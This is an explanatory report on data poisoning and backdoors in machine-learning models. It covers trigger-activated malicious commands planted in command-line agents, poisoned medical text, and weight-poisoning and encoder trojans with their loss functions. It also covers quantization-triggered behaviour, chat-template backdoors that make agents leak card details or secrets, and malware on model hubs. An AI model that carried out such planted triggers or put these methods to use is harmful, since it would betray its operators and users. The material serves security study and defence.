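| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |

In a single attempt, the 4-billion-weight agent produced the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. If every attempt with the rare trigger had an independent 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of prompts, and repeating the others did little to help the attacker.

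The agents showed almost no sign of the trojan in normal use. They never produced the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on the test prompts with the trigger removed. Their ordinary scores matched those of clean models. Right after pretraining, the attack seldom worked because the models had not yet learned to answer in a conversational format. It became more effective once they learned that format in the first stage of clean post-training, and the later stages barely weakened it.

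The form of the poison mattered as much as the trigger. Some poisoned documents were imitation conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary prose, such as notes on a software change, that stated as fact that the trigger called for the command. The imitation conversations were closer to the final task but far less effective, succeeding 3.2% of the time at the largest size with the ordinary trigger and never with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can more easily overwrite a habit of responding than correct a false belief. This fits the results, but they did not test it directly.

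However, the paper's figures imply about 200 tokens per document, so a dose of 0.1% is roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would have to try several hundred million pages. With smaller doses, the attack mostly disappeared. Five runs with 250 documents, covering all three sizes and both triggers, had no successes after post-training. Those documents were much shorter than the ones Souly and colleagues used, so the comparison is inexact. But 2,500 of them contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the dose that had reliably produced gibberish, and the success rate over 32 attempts was still only between 0 and 1.4%. A few hundred documents may be enough to plant a simple trojan in a pretrained model, but they may not be enough to control a finished agent.

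Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the largest model they tested. At the 0.1% dose, vulnerability to the ordinary trigger clearly grows with size: the least successful attack at 4 billion weights did far better than the most successful at 0.6 billion. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the attack succeeded on 20.8% of prompts at 1.7 billion weights but only 0.8% at 4 billion. These were single runs, and the larger model was also trained on more clean text. But 20.8% is higher than the result of any of the three runs at 1.7 billion weights with the full dose, so luck in training evidently has a large effect on the rare trigger. The prediction about frontier models extrapolates to models hundreds of times larger, and should be tested before it is treated as a finding.

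### Why larger models forgot a planted preference

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. Their poison had no trigger and consisted of short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as one car maker over another. They tested whether the poisoned model rated statements in favour of the first company as more likely than the same statements with the names swapped. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations.

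Before fine-tuning, poisoning 0.1% of the data had shifted the preference by about 19 points in both the smallest and largest models. After fine-tuning, the smallest model retained 7.4 points, or 40% of the shift. The model with 709 million weights retained 0.9 points and the largest 2.6, both less than 15% of the shift. When the poison was plain text without speaker labels, the effect almost disappeared in the two largest models.

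The amount of poison doesn't explain the contrast with the command-line agents. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, and so the same quantity of poison. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text, so at 0.1% their largest model saw about 20 times as much poison as their smallest and still lost more of the effect. (The growing dose may explain another of their results. At a poison rate of 0.001%, the shift before fine-tuning rose from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, as one would expect if the quantity matters more than the percentage.)

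The trigger may partly explain why some poisoned behaviors survive clean post-training better than others. Clean post-training data contains no examples with a rare trigger and few, if any, with the particular file paths, so it has little direct effect on the weights that respond to them. A general preference between two companies lacks this protection because it affects the model's answers whenever the subject comes up, and training on conversations changes how the model answers nearly everything.

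The variety of the poisoned data probably matters too. Graf and colleagues used only 40 hand-written questions and answers per experiment, and their larger models must have seen each one thousands of times. Hu and colleagues had a language model write documents on 10,000 topics in up to 50 styles. A model that repeatedly sees the same few sentences may have memorised the wording without adopting the general claim. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because the imitation conversations also covered thousands of topics and did poorly.

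The two studies also used different measures. One counted a success if an exact command appeared at least once in 32 attempts, and the other compared the probabilities of two sentences, using 20 test questions for each pair of companies. Differences of a point or two are hard to interpret on a test that small. The model sizes overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion weights, so a trend that reversed above that range would fit both sets of results. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train the same models on both kinds of poison. Until then, neither study justifies a general rule that larger models retain the effects of poisoning more or less than smaller ones.

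### False medical text and general damage

Poisoned data can do harm without a trigger in fields where people rely on facts, such as medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced a small part of The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, with false medical articles. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make models more likely to repeat medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the results of one experiment, in which replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%.

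The rise is modest, but the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical language models, so a hospital choosing between them would have no warning. A model's exposure to poisoning varies by subject. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, most of the medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed, an archive of biomedical papers that a stranger can't easily alter. The names of specific medicines are among the rarest terms, so there would be less correct text to counter a false claim about an obscure drug than one about strokes.

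Alber and colleagues' defence checks the model's output rather than its training data. A program compares each medical statement with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships between things like drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about one in five warnings was a false alarm. The check is also limited by how complete the database is.

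A different kind of damage is a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text as the share of poison ε grows. They compared the perplexity P of a poisoned model with that of a clean model trained in the same way, and found that the relative increase roughly followed a power law:

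Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C εᵃ

The simplest theory predicts that the exponent a is 2. A clean model at its best setting is at a smooth minimum of the loss. A little poison moves the weights a distance proportional to ε, and near the minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. In experiments by Halder and colleagues, a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. They show that fractional values can arise when rare examples contain much of the useful information. A training method that limits the influence of extreme examples also limits the poison, but it loses some of that information. In a simplified model that they solved exactly, the best compromise between limiting the poison and keeping the information gives a fractional exponent. They present the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

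They did not measure attack success, and they used larger shares of poison than the studies of trojans, so their law can't be used to estimate how many documents a trojan needs. A trojan that makes up a millionth of the training data can work nearly every time while the model's general quality hardly changes.

### Filtering the training data

The filters that developers already apply to web text are not designed to find poison, and they remove it at roughly the same rate as everything else. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments got through, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments, a difference they did not consider significant.

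Filters designed to find poison in labelled images usually work on features. In a feature collision attack, a poisoned image labelled as a frog has to sit among the aeroplanes in feature space, so most of its nearest neighbours have a different label. The defence in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) compares each image's label with those of its neighbours and removes images that disagree with the majority. An attacker could weaken this check by planting more poisons around one target, enough that they become each other's neighbours.

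Two other methods look for trojans with false labels, and both start by training a model on the suspect data. Activation clustering takes all the examples with one label and sorts their features into two groups. If somebody has added stamped dogs to the fish, the real fish may fall into one group and the dogs into a smaller one. The spectral signature method looks for the direction v in which the features of a class vary most. With hᵢ for the features of example i and μ for the class average, it gives each example the score

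sᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)²

and removes the examples with the highest scores, on the assumption that the poison causes much of the variation. Both methods can mistake an unusual but genuine group for an attack. In a set of chest X-rays, that group might be patients with a rare condition, whose scans the hospitals can least afford to lose. Both also need examples sorted into classes, which ordinary web text is not.

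Poisoned documents are hard to filter out of a language model's training data. If 250 documents can plant a simple trojan, a filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents fails when 25,000 of them reach it, because 250 would get through. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch almost all of the poison. But a filter that wrongly rejected one good document in a thousand would discard a million from a collection of a billion.

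Filters may also have little to detect. The poison that worked best on the command-line agents was ordinary prose, and the more effective trigger was an everyday file path. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a response to a prompt that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for that prompt would find nothing.

Hu and colleagues therefore think it more practical to monitor what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent must issue a command, and its operator can run that command in an isolated environment, restrict the agent to a list of permitted commands, or ask a person to approve risky ones. These checks could stop a malicious download even if nobody found the poisoned data. They wouldn't help a patient who reads false medical advice, because the text itself does the harm.

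## Trojans carried from a pretrained model into the models built on it

The publisher of a pretrained model can build a trojan into it directly and test it before release, whereas someone who poisons a dataset depends on other people's training to produce one. But the publisher can't be sure the trojan will still work after developers download the model and train it further on data the publisher can't see. Attacks differ mainly in how much the publisher has to guess about that later training and how well the trojan survives it.

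### BadNets and the Swedish traffic signs

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) ran an early test of whether a trojan in a pretrained model survives in models built on it. They trained a model to recognise US stop, speed-limit and warning signs, and poisoned part of the training data by stamping a small square on the signs and giving them random wrong labels. The poisoned model classified 86.4% of clean signs correctly, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without poisoned data. Its accuracy on signs with the square was 1.3%.

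The researchers then acted as a developer who downloads this model to recognise Swedish signs. They kept the encoder unchanged and retrained the three layers after it from scratch, using only clean Swedish signs. They did the same with the trojan-free US model for comparison.

| US model that the Swedish model was built on | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the square |
|---|---|---|
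| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Trojaned | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Trojaned and strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The square lowered the trojaned model's accuracy by 13.3 points and the honest model's by 2.5, so the trojan accounts for about 11 points, far less than the 85 points lost by the original US model. The 25% loss given in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version of the trojan. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons at the end of the encoder that were active only when the square was present, and multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20. Accuracy on signs with the square then fell to 25 points below the honest model's. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 4.4 points below the honest model's, which a careful developer might have noticed.

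This attacker doesn't need to know anything about Swedish signs and relies only on the developer keeping the encoder. However, the attacker can only cause errors in the Swedish model, not choose which wrong answer it gives.

### Why fine-tuning can leave a trojan in place

A trojan in a frozen layer survives because training doesn't touch it. But a trojan can also survive in layers that the developer does retrain. Suppose a weight w multiplies a feature h on its way to the next layer. The gradient for that weight is

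∂L/∂w = δh

where δ is the rate at which the loss changes with the next layer's input. If h responds only to the trigger, it is zero on every clean image. The gradient is then zero as well, and training on clean images leaves the weight where it was, however long the training lasts. Gu and colleagues saw that the neurons that had responded to the square in the US model still responded to it in the Swedish one.

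In most real networks, many features respond both to the trigger and to ordinary inputs, so fine-tuning disturbs them, especially in the layers nearest the output. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) describes fine-tuning as erasing trojans in the higher layers of a language model, and therefore puts its own trojan in the first layers.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, worked out when fine-tuning weakens a trojan. Write L_T for the trojan's loss, which is low when the trigger works, and L_F for the loss that the developer reduces by fine-tuning. One fine-tuning step of size η changes the trojan's loss by roughly

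ΔL_T ≈ −η ∇L_T · ∇L_F

If the gradients for the new task and the trojan point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and a training step that improves the new task also strengthens the trojan. If they point in opposing directions, the dot product is negative and the trojan's loss rises. If they are unrelated, the dot product is close to zero and the trojan keeps about the same strength.

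*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) uses the same approximation for language models that act as agents. It adds a second factor, the strength of the trojan at release, because a trojan that starts with a very low loss can have its loss rise further before it stops working. In the training pipeline tested, most of the weakening happened while the agent learned to imitate good examples. Some attacks still worked after the reinforcement learning that followed, in which the agent practised tasks and received a score.

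### Planning for the developer's fine-tuning

An attacker who knows how fine-tuning weakens a trojan can train against it. Kurita and colleagues had the attacker minimise

L_T(w) + λ max(0, −∇L_T · ∇L_F)

The second term is a penalty that applies only when the two gradients conflict, and λ sets its size. The attacker can't calculate L_F exactly without the developer's data, but can estimate it from a similar public dataset.

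A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or piece of a word. The researchers also replaced the embeddings of the trigger, which consisted of rare words, with an average of the embeddings of words that the model associated with the answer they wanted. Rare words seldom appear in the developer's data, so their embeddings receive almost no gradient and barely change.

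They tested this on BERT, a widely used language model from Google, which they fine-tuned to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Fine-tuning changed all the weights. The table gives the share of negative sentences whose label the trigger changed to positive. "Aggressive" fine-tuning used steps 2.5 times as large and batches of 8 examples instead of 32.

| Attacker's data | Fine-tuning | Simple poisoning | Penalty | Penalty and new embeddings |
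|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the developer's | Standard | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Other film reviews | Standard | 14.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Same as the developer's | Aggressive | 39.5% | 50.5% | 63.1% |
| Other film reviews | Aggressive | 10.3% | 29.6% | 52.8% |

The penalty helps less than the second row suggests. When the attacker used reviews from Yelp or Amazon instead, simple poisoning also succeeded every time under standard fine-tuning. Under aggressive fine-tuning with those two datasets, the penalty alone did worse than simple poisoning. Only the penalty combined with new embeddings was consistently strong, and it never fell below 50% in the sentiment tests.

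The larger steps caused nearly all of the weakening. Alone, they reduced the success of the full attack from 100% to 65%, whereas smaller batches alone reduced it to 99.7%. Aggressive fine-tuning lowered a clean model's accuracy by only two points, so a developer could use it as a precaution, but a well-made trojan would still work more than half the time.

The attack was less successful on a spam filter. With the developer's own emails, the full attack got 57.8% of spam through. With a different set of emails it got 60.5% through, but the filter's score on clean emails fell from 99.0 to 68.8, so low that nobody would keep using it. Kurita and colleagues suggest that a trigger can't easily outweigh the many strong, repeated signs of spam in these emails.

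The attacker therefore has to know what the developer will use the model for and have data from a similar task, but doesn't need the exact data or training settings. The trigger can be a familiar name rather than an odd word. In one test, using the names of five technology companies as triggers made the model classify every negative sentence as positive. A company could use such a trojan to improve its own ratings without adding anything unusual to the input.

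### Targets that the published model doesn't contain

The pretrained model may not have the class the attacker wants to imitate. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that recognises celebrities. The attacker expects a certain company to build a face-recognition system for its employees on top of this model, and wants a trigger that makes the system identify anybody as one particular employee.

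The attacker collects photographs of that employee and calculates φ, the features that they typically produce at layer K. With F for the whole model and F_K for its first K layers, the attacker trains the model to reduce

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ D(F_K(x + trigger), φ)

The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary pictures. The second is the distance between the features of a picture with the trigger and those of the employee. The attacker then restores the original last layer, so the published model has no class for the employee, and nobody can find the trojan by examining the model's classes. Later the company adds the employee as a class, using unaltered photographs. This training links features like φ to the employee's name, which completes the trojan.

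Yao and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, traffic signs, faces and irises. With between 3 and 50 images of the target, the trigger worked in at least 96.6% of cases on every task. With a single image, the average success rate ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces. Smartphone photographs of a stop sign on a US street were enough for a 100% success rate against a US sign classifier. The researchers also planted trojans for several politicians at once, since an attacker might not know which of them will be the next president. The success rate was near 100% for up to three politicians but fell to 60% for nine.

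They describe the resulting models as about as accurate as clean ones. This is true for three of the tasks, but the face model was 91.8% accurate, compared with 97.4% for the clean version. A developer would see the gap only by building a second model on a clean pretrained model.

The attack depends heavily on which layers the developer freezes. In a 16-layer face model with a trojan at the 14th layer, the success rate dropped to 0% if the developer retrained any earlier layer. The attacker would prefer to use an early layer, but training the trojan there usually failed because early layers produce too many features to control. However, an attacker who publishes the model can tell developers which layers to freeze, as honest publishers often do. Developers have a good reason to comply, since retraining the whole model on a small dataset made it less accurate.

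### Encoders with trojans for many tasks

Many encoders learn from unlabelled pictures and have no classes at all. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, showed that such an encoder can pass a trojan to classifiers for different tasks. The attacker takes a clean encoder f and trains an altered copy f′, using a collection of unlabelled pictures x and one reference picture r of the target class, such as a truck. With s for the similarity of two lists of features, and averages taken over the collection, the attacker minimises L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where

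L₀ = −average of s(f′(x + trigger), f′(r))

L₁ = −s(f′(r), f(r))

L₂ = −average of s(f′(x), f(x))

The first loss trains the encoder to give every picture with the trigger features similar to the truck's. The second keeps the truck's features unchanged, so that a downstream classifier will still label it a truck. The third does the same for all other clean pictures, which keeps the encoder useful.

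In six combinations of datasets, the attack success rate was between 95.0% and 99.7%. Accuracy on clean pictures changed by less than one percentage point in most cases. The attack also worked on public encoders from Google and OpenAI, so the attacker can be a third party who republishes someone else's model. The unlabelled pictures need not resemble the original training data. When Jia and colleagues used photographs of food, the success rate was still between 84.8% and 98.2%.

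The choice of reference picture mattered much more. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with one photograph of a truck, 11.6% with a second, and 0.2% with a third. The attack works only if the developer's classifier recognises the reference picture as a truck, which the attacker can't check in advance. Using all three photographs together gave a success rate of 99.2%. The attacker therefore needs to know one class that the developer will use, and benefits from having several pictures of it. These classifiers left the encoder unchanged, so the experiments didn't test the effect of fine-tuning.

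Attackers do not need to know any class. In the attacks on language models that Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examine in *Patronus*, the publisher ties each trigger to a list of features chosen in advance, regardless of the rest of the text. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on BERT with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. In a clean model, a text's features with and without a trigger had a similarity of 0.97. In the trojaned model, the features depended almost entirely on the trigger. Adding one to a text reduced the similarity to 0.08, while different texts with a trigger had a similarity of 0.99 to one another.

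The drawback of this generality is that the attacker who publishes the model can't decide which label the chosen features will get, because that depends on the developer's later training. The attacker can plant several triggers with very different features to improve the odds that one leads to a useful label, but would have to try them on the finished system to find out whether any does.

Zhao and colleagues write that such trojans remain intact throughout fine-tuning. Yet they also argue that fine-tuning shifts a model's features so much that defences based on those features fail. A trigger can still have some effect after such a shift, but whether the trojan survives has to be measured in each case.

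### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In recent tests on language models, trojans designed to last survived fine-tuning far better than simple ones. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) planted trojans in models that judged the sentiment of text, then fine-tuned the models on programming and mathematics problems. Simple trojans kept less than 30% of their effect in every model, and often none in the larger ones. A trojan that the researchers designed to last kept 99–100%.

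The 99–100% result somewhat overstates how well the attack survives fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning included some of the original sentiment data, which a developer might add to stop the model from forgetting its first task. When the researchers left that data out and updated all the weights, the attack success rate fell to 67% and accuracy on sentiment fell to 81%. When they froze part of the model instead, the trojan survived completely. Precautions that preserve a model's useful abilities apparently also help preserve its trojans.

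*MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a trojan that partly survived fine-tuning. The trojan responds to the length of the input instead of any particular word, and makes the model reveal its operator's instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the trojan still worked about 40% of the time, which is enough for an attacker who can send many inputs. The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model built on a clean original, so its accuracy would have given the developer no reason for suspicion.

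Attacks on graph foundation models, which are trained on networks such as papers linked by citations, also differ in how well they survive fine-tuning. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) reports that earlier attacks lost some of their effect when developers fine-tuned the encoder, while one with a component designed for persistence stayed highly successful.

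In some newer attacks, fine-tuning activates the trojan. The attacker in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) uses their own data to simulate the developer's fine-tuning, then adjusts an image encoder so that the trojan is inactive in the published version and becomes active in fine-tuned ones. A developer who tests the encoder only before fine-tuning could therefore miss the trojan.

Researchers tested all of these attacks against fine-tuning that they chose themselves. A real publisher would have to release one version of the weights without knowing what each developer will do with it, and would probably get less reliable results. But the publisher doesn't need to succeed with every developer, and a popular model gives the attack many chances.

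### Adapters, merged models and compressed copies

Developers increasingly share something smaller than a whole model. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that a user adds to a pretrained model. In a common type called LoRA, the adapter changes a large table of weights W₀ by adding the product of two narrow tables:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains almost 16.8 million numbers. Tables B and A with a width of 32 contain about 262,000 in total, one sixty-fourth as many. Adapters therefore take little computing power to train and little time to download, for attackers as well as other users. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) demonstrated in a laboratory that an adapter can carry a trojan that makes a language-model agent leak a secret.

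It is easier to attack users by publishing a trojaned adapter than by publishing a trojaned encoder. Users usually run a finished adapter as it is, without further fine-tuning that could weaken the trojan. The attacker also knows the task, having built the adapter for it. Getting the large model from a trusted company does not protect users from a trojan in the adapter.

An even smaller add-on can carry a trojan. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (Xue, Lai and colleagues, 2025) studies models that combine text with the links between texts. Users adapt these models with a prompt, which here is a short list of numbers added to the features of every item. The researchers put a trojan in the prompt without changing any of the model's weights, and they report that the attack still worked acceptably after defensive fine-tuning. But their attacker knows the labelled training data and even the texts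 that the model will later classify, which is a strong assumption about a stranger on a public hub.

Merging is a less predictable route. In its simplest form, a developer takes several models fine-tuned from the same original w₀ and adds up a share of each one's changes:

w = w₀ + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + …

If a developer merges two models in equal shares and one has a trojan, the merged model gets half of the change that created the trojan, which may be too little for the trigger to work. A publisher who expects this could exaggerate the change, much as Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights of their trigger neurons, but would risk the same loss of accuracy. The publisher normally doesn't know the shares or the other models. But merging involves no training, which could otherwise weaken what remains of the change. Haryati and Zychlinski cite work from 2024 by Liu and colleagues on how trojaned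 adapters spread through merges and repeated uploads.

Compression creates a different problem, because a model can behave well at full precision and badly once somebody has compressed it. In a simple form of quantizing, which rounds every weight to a multiple of c, the compressed weight is

q(w) = c × round(w / c)

If compression rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. The attacker makes a model with the hidden behaviour and notes the rounding range that each weight falls in. They then retrain the model to behave normally while keeping every weight within its range. The full-precision model now passes its tests, but rounding it gives the same compressed model as before, with the hidden behaviour restored. In 2025 researchers extended the attack to the more complicated rounding used in GGUF, a popular file format for running compressed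 language models on personal computers.

The attacker must know which compression method people will use, which is easy to guess when a format is popular. The attacker has less need to know the user's task, since people commonly run compressed models without training them further. Fine-tuning before compression should weaken the attack, as it can push weights out of the ranges the attack relies on. Compressed copies are common on public hubs, and a good test result for the original doesn't show that any of them is safe.

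### The hospitals' encoder

Suppose the publisher of the encoder that the three hospitals downloaded wants a trigger that makes the hospitals' model miss a collapsed lung. The method of Jia and colleagues is well suited to this attack if the hospitals freeze the encoder and train only a new last layer. The attacker would need a few scans of healthy chests as reference pictures, and the hospitals' model would have to classify at least one of them correctly. Because a good model would do this, the hospitals' efforts to make their model accurate also help the attacker.

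If the hospitals fine-tune every layer, they would probably remove a trojan like the one Yao and colleagues planted, but might not remove one designed to survive full fine-tuning. They would also be tempted to freeze most of the encoder, because retraining all of it on few labelled scans could reduce accuracy.

The attacker also has to foresee how the model will be used. A laboratory that publishes a general encoder for web images may never have heard of the hospitals. To attack them, it would have to guess that somebody will use the encoder for chest X-rays, or plant triggers that aren't tied to a task. None of the experiments on image encoders used medical scans, where features learned from web pictures may fit less well and fine-tuning may have to change the encoder more. The risk to the hospitals is real, but we can't estimate its size from success rates on images of trucks and traffic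 signs.

### Trojans outside the laboratory

There seems to be no public record of a criminal planting a trojan in a model's weights and using it against people who had downloaded the model. The best-known example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration by the company Mithril Security, which hid an altered language model on Hugging Face in 2023 to show how such a model could spread false news. The company had edited the model to give a false answer to a factual question without a separate trigger, so PoisonGPT wasn't strictly a trojan.

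In a review of earlier attacks by Haryati and Zychlinski, who work for the security company JFrog, the malicious models found on public hubs carry malware, while the trojans in weights are all demonstrations. Real attackers may prefer malware because it needs no trigger and they don't have to guess how a model will be fine-tuned.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none, because a trojan's effects can pass for ordinary mistakes and users have overlooked much plainer warning signs. In 2017 Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pretrained models, and found one model whose file didn't match its published hash. They suspected that its maker had updated the file and forgotten to change the hash. Anyone who checked would have seen the mismatch, but although the model had 49 stars and 24 user comments, none of the comments mentioned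 it.

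## Model and dataset files that carry malware

Several attackers have used model hubs to spread malware. They only need to get code running on the victim's computer, and a model repository offers several ways to do that because it usually contains more than weights.

### Files that run code when they load

Python, the language of most machine-learning software, comes with a module called pickle that saves objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. Whoever creates the file can therefore make it run code as soon as somebody loads it, with that person's access to documents and passwords. PyTorch, a popular library for training models, uses pickle in its file format. If the three hospitals downloaded their encoder as a pickle file, malicious code in it could reach the patients' scans before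 anyone had tested the model.

Loading a model file in the safetensors format runs none of the publisher's code, because the file contains no instructions. It has a header that lists each table of weights with its size and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader also rejects a file if the listed tables don't fill it exactly, as Düzgün points out, so an attacker can't attach a program to the end.

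The safetensors format protects only against malicious code in the weights file. The same repository can include scripts, custom loading code and a chat template, which can carry malicious code whatever format the weights are in. Safetensors also accepts any numbers as weights, so it doesn't protect against a trojan encoded in them.

Publishers supply their own loading code when the standard libraries don't support a model's design. Hugging Face's libraries are meant to refuse to run this code unless the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. A user can turn it on without looking at the code. Nguyen and colleagues give examples of developers who turned it on in the same command that loaded a model that had a public security warning.

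For a time, the setting that stops custom code from running without the user's agreement didn't always work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes three flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image-generating models with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked a repository for custom code in one step and loaded the code in another, and the check could miss code that was then loaded. A malicious repository could therefore run its code without the user's agreement. Two of the flaws were rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and the third was rated 7.5.

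The security company Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March 2026. Hugging Face fixed all three on 1 May by moving the check to the step that loads the code, and Zafran published the details on 27 July. Infosecurity Magazine mentions no attack that used them, but anyone still running an older version of the library is exposed. Zafran also says it found a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models.

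### Hidden instructions in chat templates

A chat model takes one continuous text as input. Before each reply, a small script called the chat template joins the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier answers into that text and marks who wrote what. GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, stores the template in the same file as the weights, while other formats usually keep it in a separate file in the repository.

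Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, studied what happens when somebody alters the template and republishes the model. With m for the conversation, T for the original template and π for a hidden instruction, the altered template T′ produces

T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The user never sees π, but the model treats it as an instruction from its operator. Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as before, so ordinary tests show nothing unusual. The effect is much like that of a trojan, but the attacker doesn't have to train anything or change any weights.

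In the main experiment, the hidden instruction was to answer factual questions wrongly but plausibly. Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models on 500 questions per condition, using the original and altered templates, each with and without the trigger. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the altered template was used with the trigger, and hardly changed in the other conditions. Within a model series, the larger models followed the hidden instruction more reliably.

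| Model | Accuracy with the original template | Accuracy with the altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 90.0% | 67.6% |

These numbers mostly measure how well a model follows its operator's instructions, including bad ones. Fogel and colleagues found that the attack worked better on models that were better at following instructions, though they don't claim to have shown the cause.

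In a second experiment, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web link in the answer. The models did so 90% of the time when the link was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the reply and 67% when it was encoded. The paper's summary gives success rates above 80%, which is true only for the visible and hidden links.

According to the summary, the results also hold across four inference engines, the programs that run a model. Only three of the 18 models were tested on all four. Their results differed between engines by less than five percentage points on average, as one would expect, because each engine runs the template before passing any text to the model.

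The attack was less consistent against agents. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, agents followed the hidden instruction in 60.9% of cases with one model, 68.9% with another and 19.2% with a third. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent a test customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials and then completed the purchase as usual.

Defences that mark or filter suspicious text from outside sources made almost no difference, because the template adds its instruction elsewhere. One defence reduced the attack's success on a second set of tasks from 83.0% to 36.2%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate task.

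Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. They report that none of the hub's security scans raised a warning, and show a screenshot for one model. They had told Hugging Face about the problem on 6 June 2025, and a week later the company replied that this was not a vulnerability in its system. It planned no immediate changes but said it would consider the issue in future versions. On 20 June the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, replied that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download.

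Both replies are defensible in a narrow sense, because the software worked as designed. But most users have no reason to suspect a template, and a hub is much better placed to check one. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted about 1.8 million GGUF files, which contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates. A small team could read all of them and then read only new ones.

Users can compare a downloaded template with the one in the original maker's repository. This finds any change, including harmless ones such as the instructions that organisations often add. Fogel and colleagues also suggest automatic rules for spotting suspicious templates, but warn that an attacker who knew the rules could get around them.

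### Malware on Hugging Face in 2026

Some attackers use a hub only as free, reputable storage for malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* describes a campaign from early 2026 in which a fake Android security app fetched malware from a Hugging Face dataset. The security company Bitdefender, which discovered the campaign, believed the malware had infected thousands of people. Hugging Face removed the files after Bitdefender reported them.

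Other attackers want developers to download their files. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Early in May somebody published an imitation on Hugging Face with a similar name and almost the same description. Users who followed the instructions on its page ran a script that installed a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. The security company HiddenLayer reported the imitation on 7 May in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), and Hugging Face disabled it. HiddenLayer then found six more repositories with a similar script.

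According to The Hacker News (2026), the fake model had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours and reached first place on the hub's list of trending repositories. These figures are a poor guide to the number of victims. Infosecurity Magazine quotes HiddenLayer as saying they "were almost certainly artificially inflated", and heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* says that most of the likes came from automated accounts. People who downloaded the repository also had to run the script before it could do harm. None of these reports gives the number of infected computers. The case shows that an attacker can fake popularity, which many developers treat as a sign that a model is safe.

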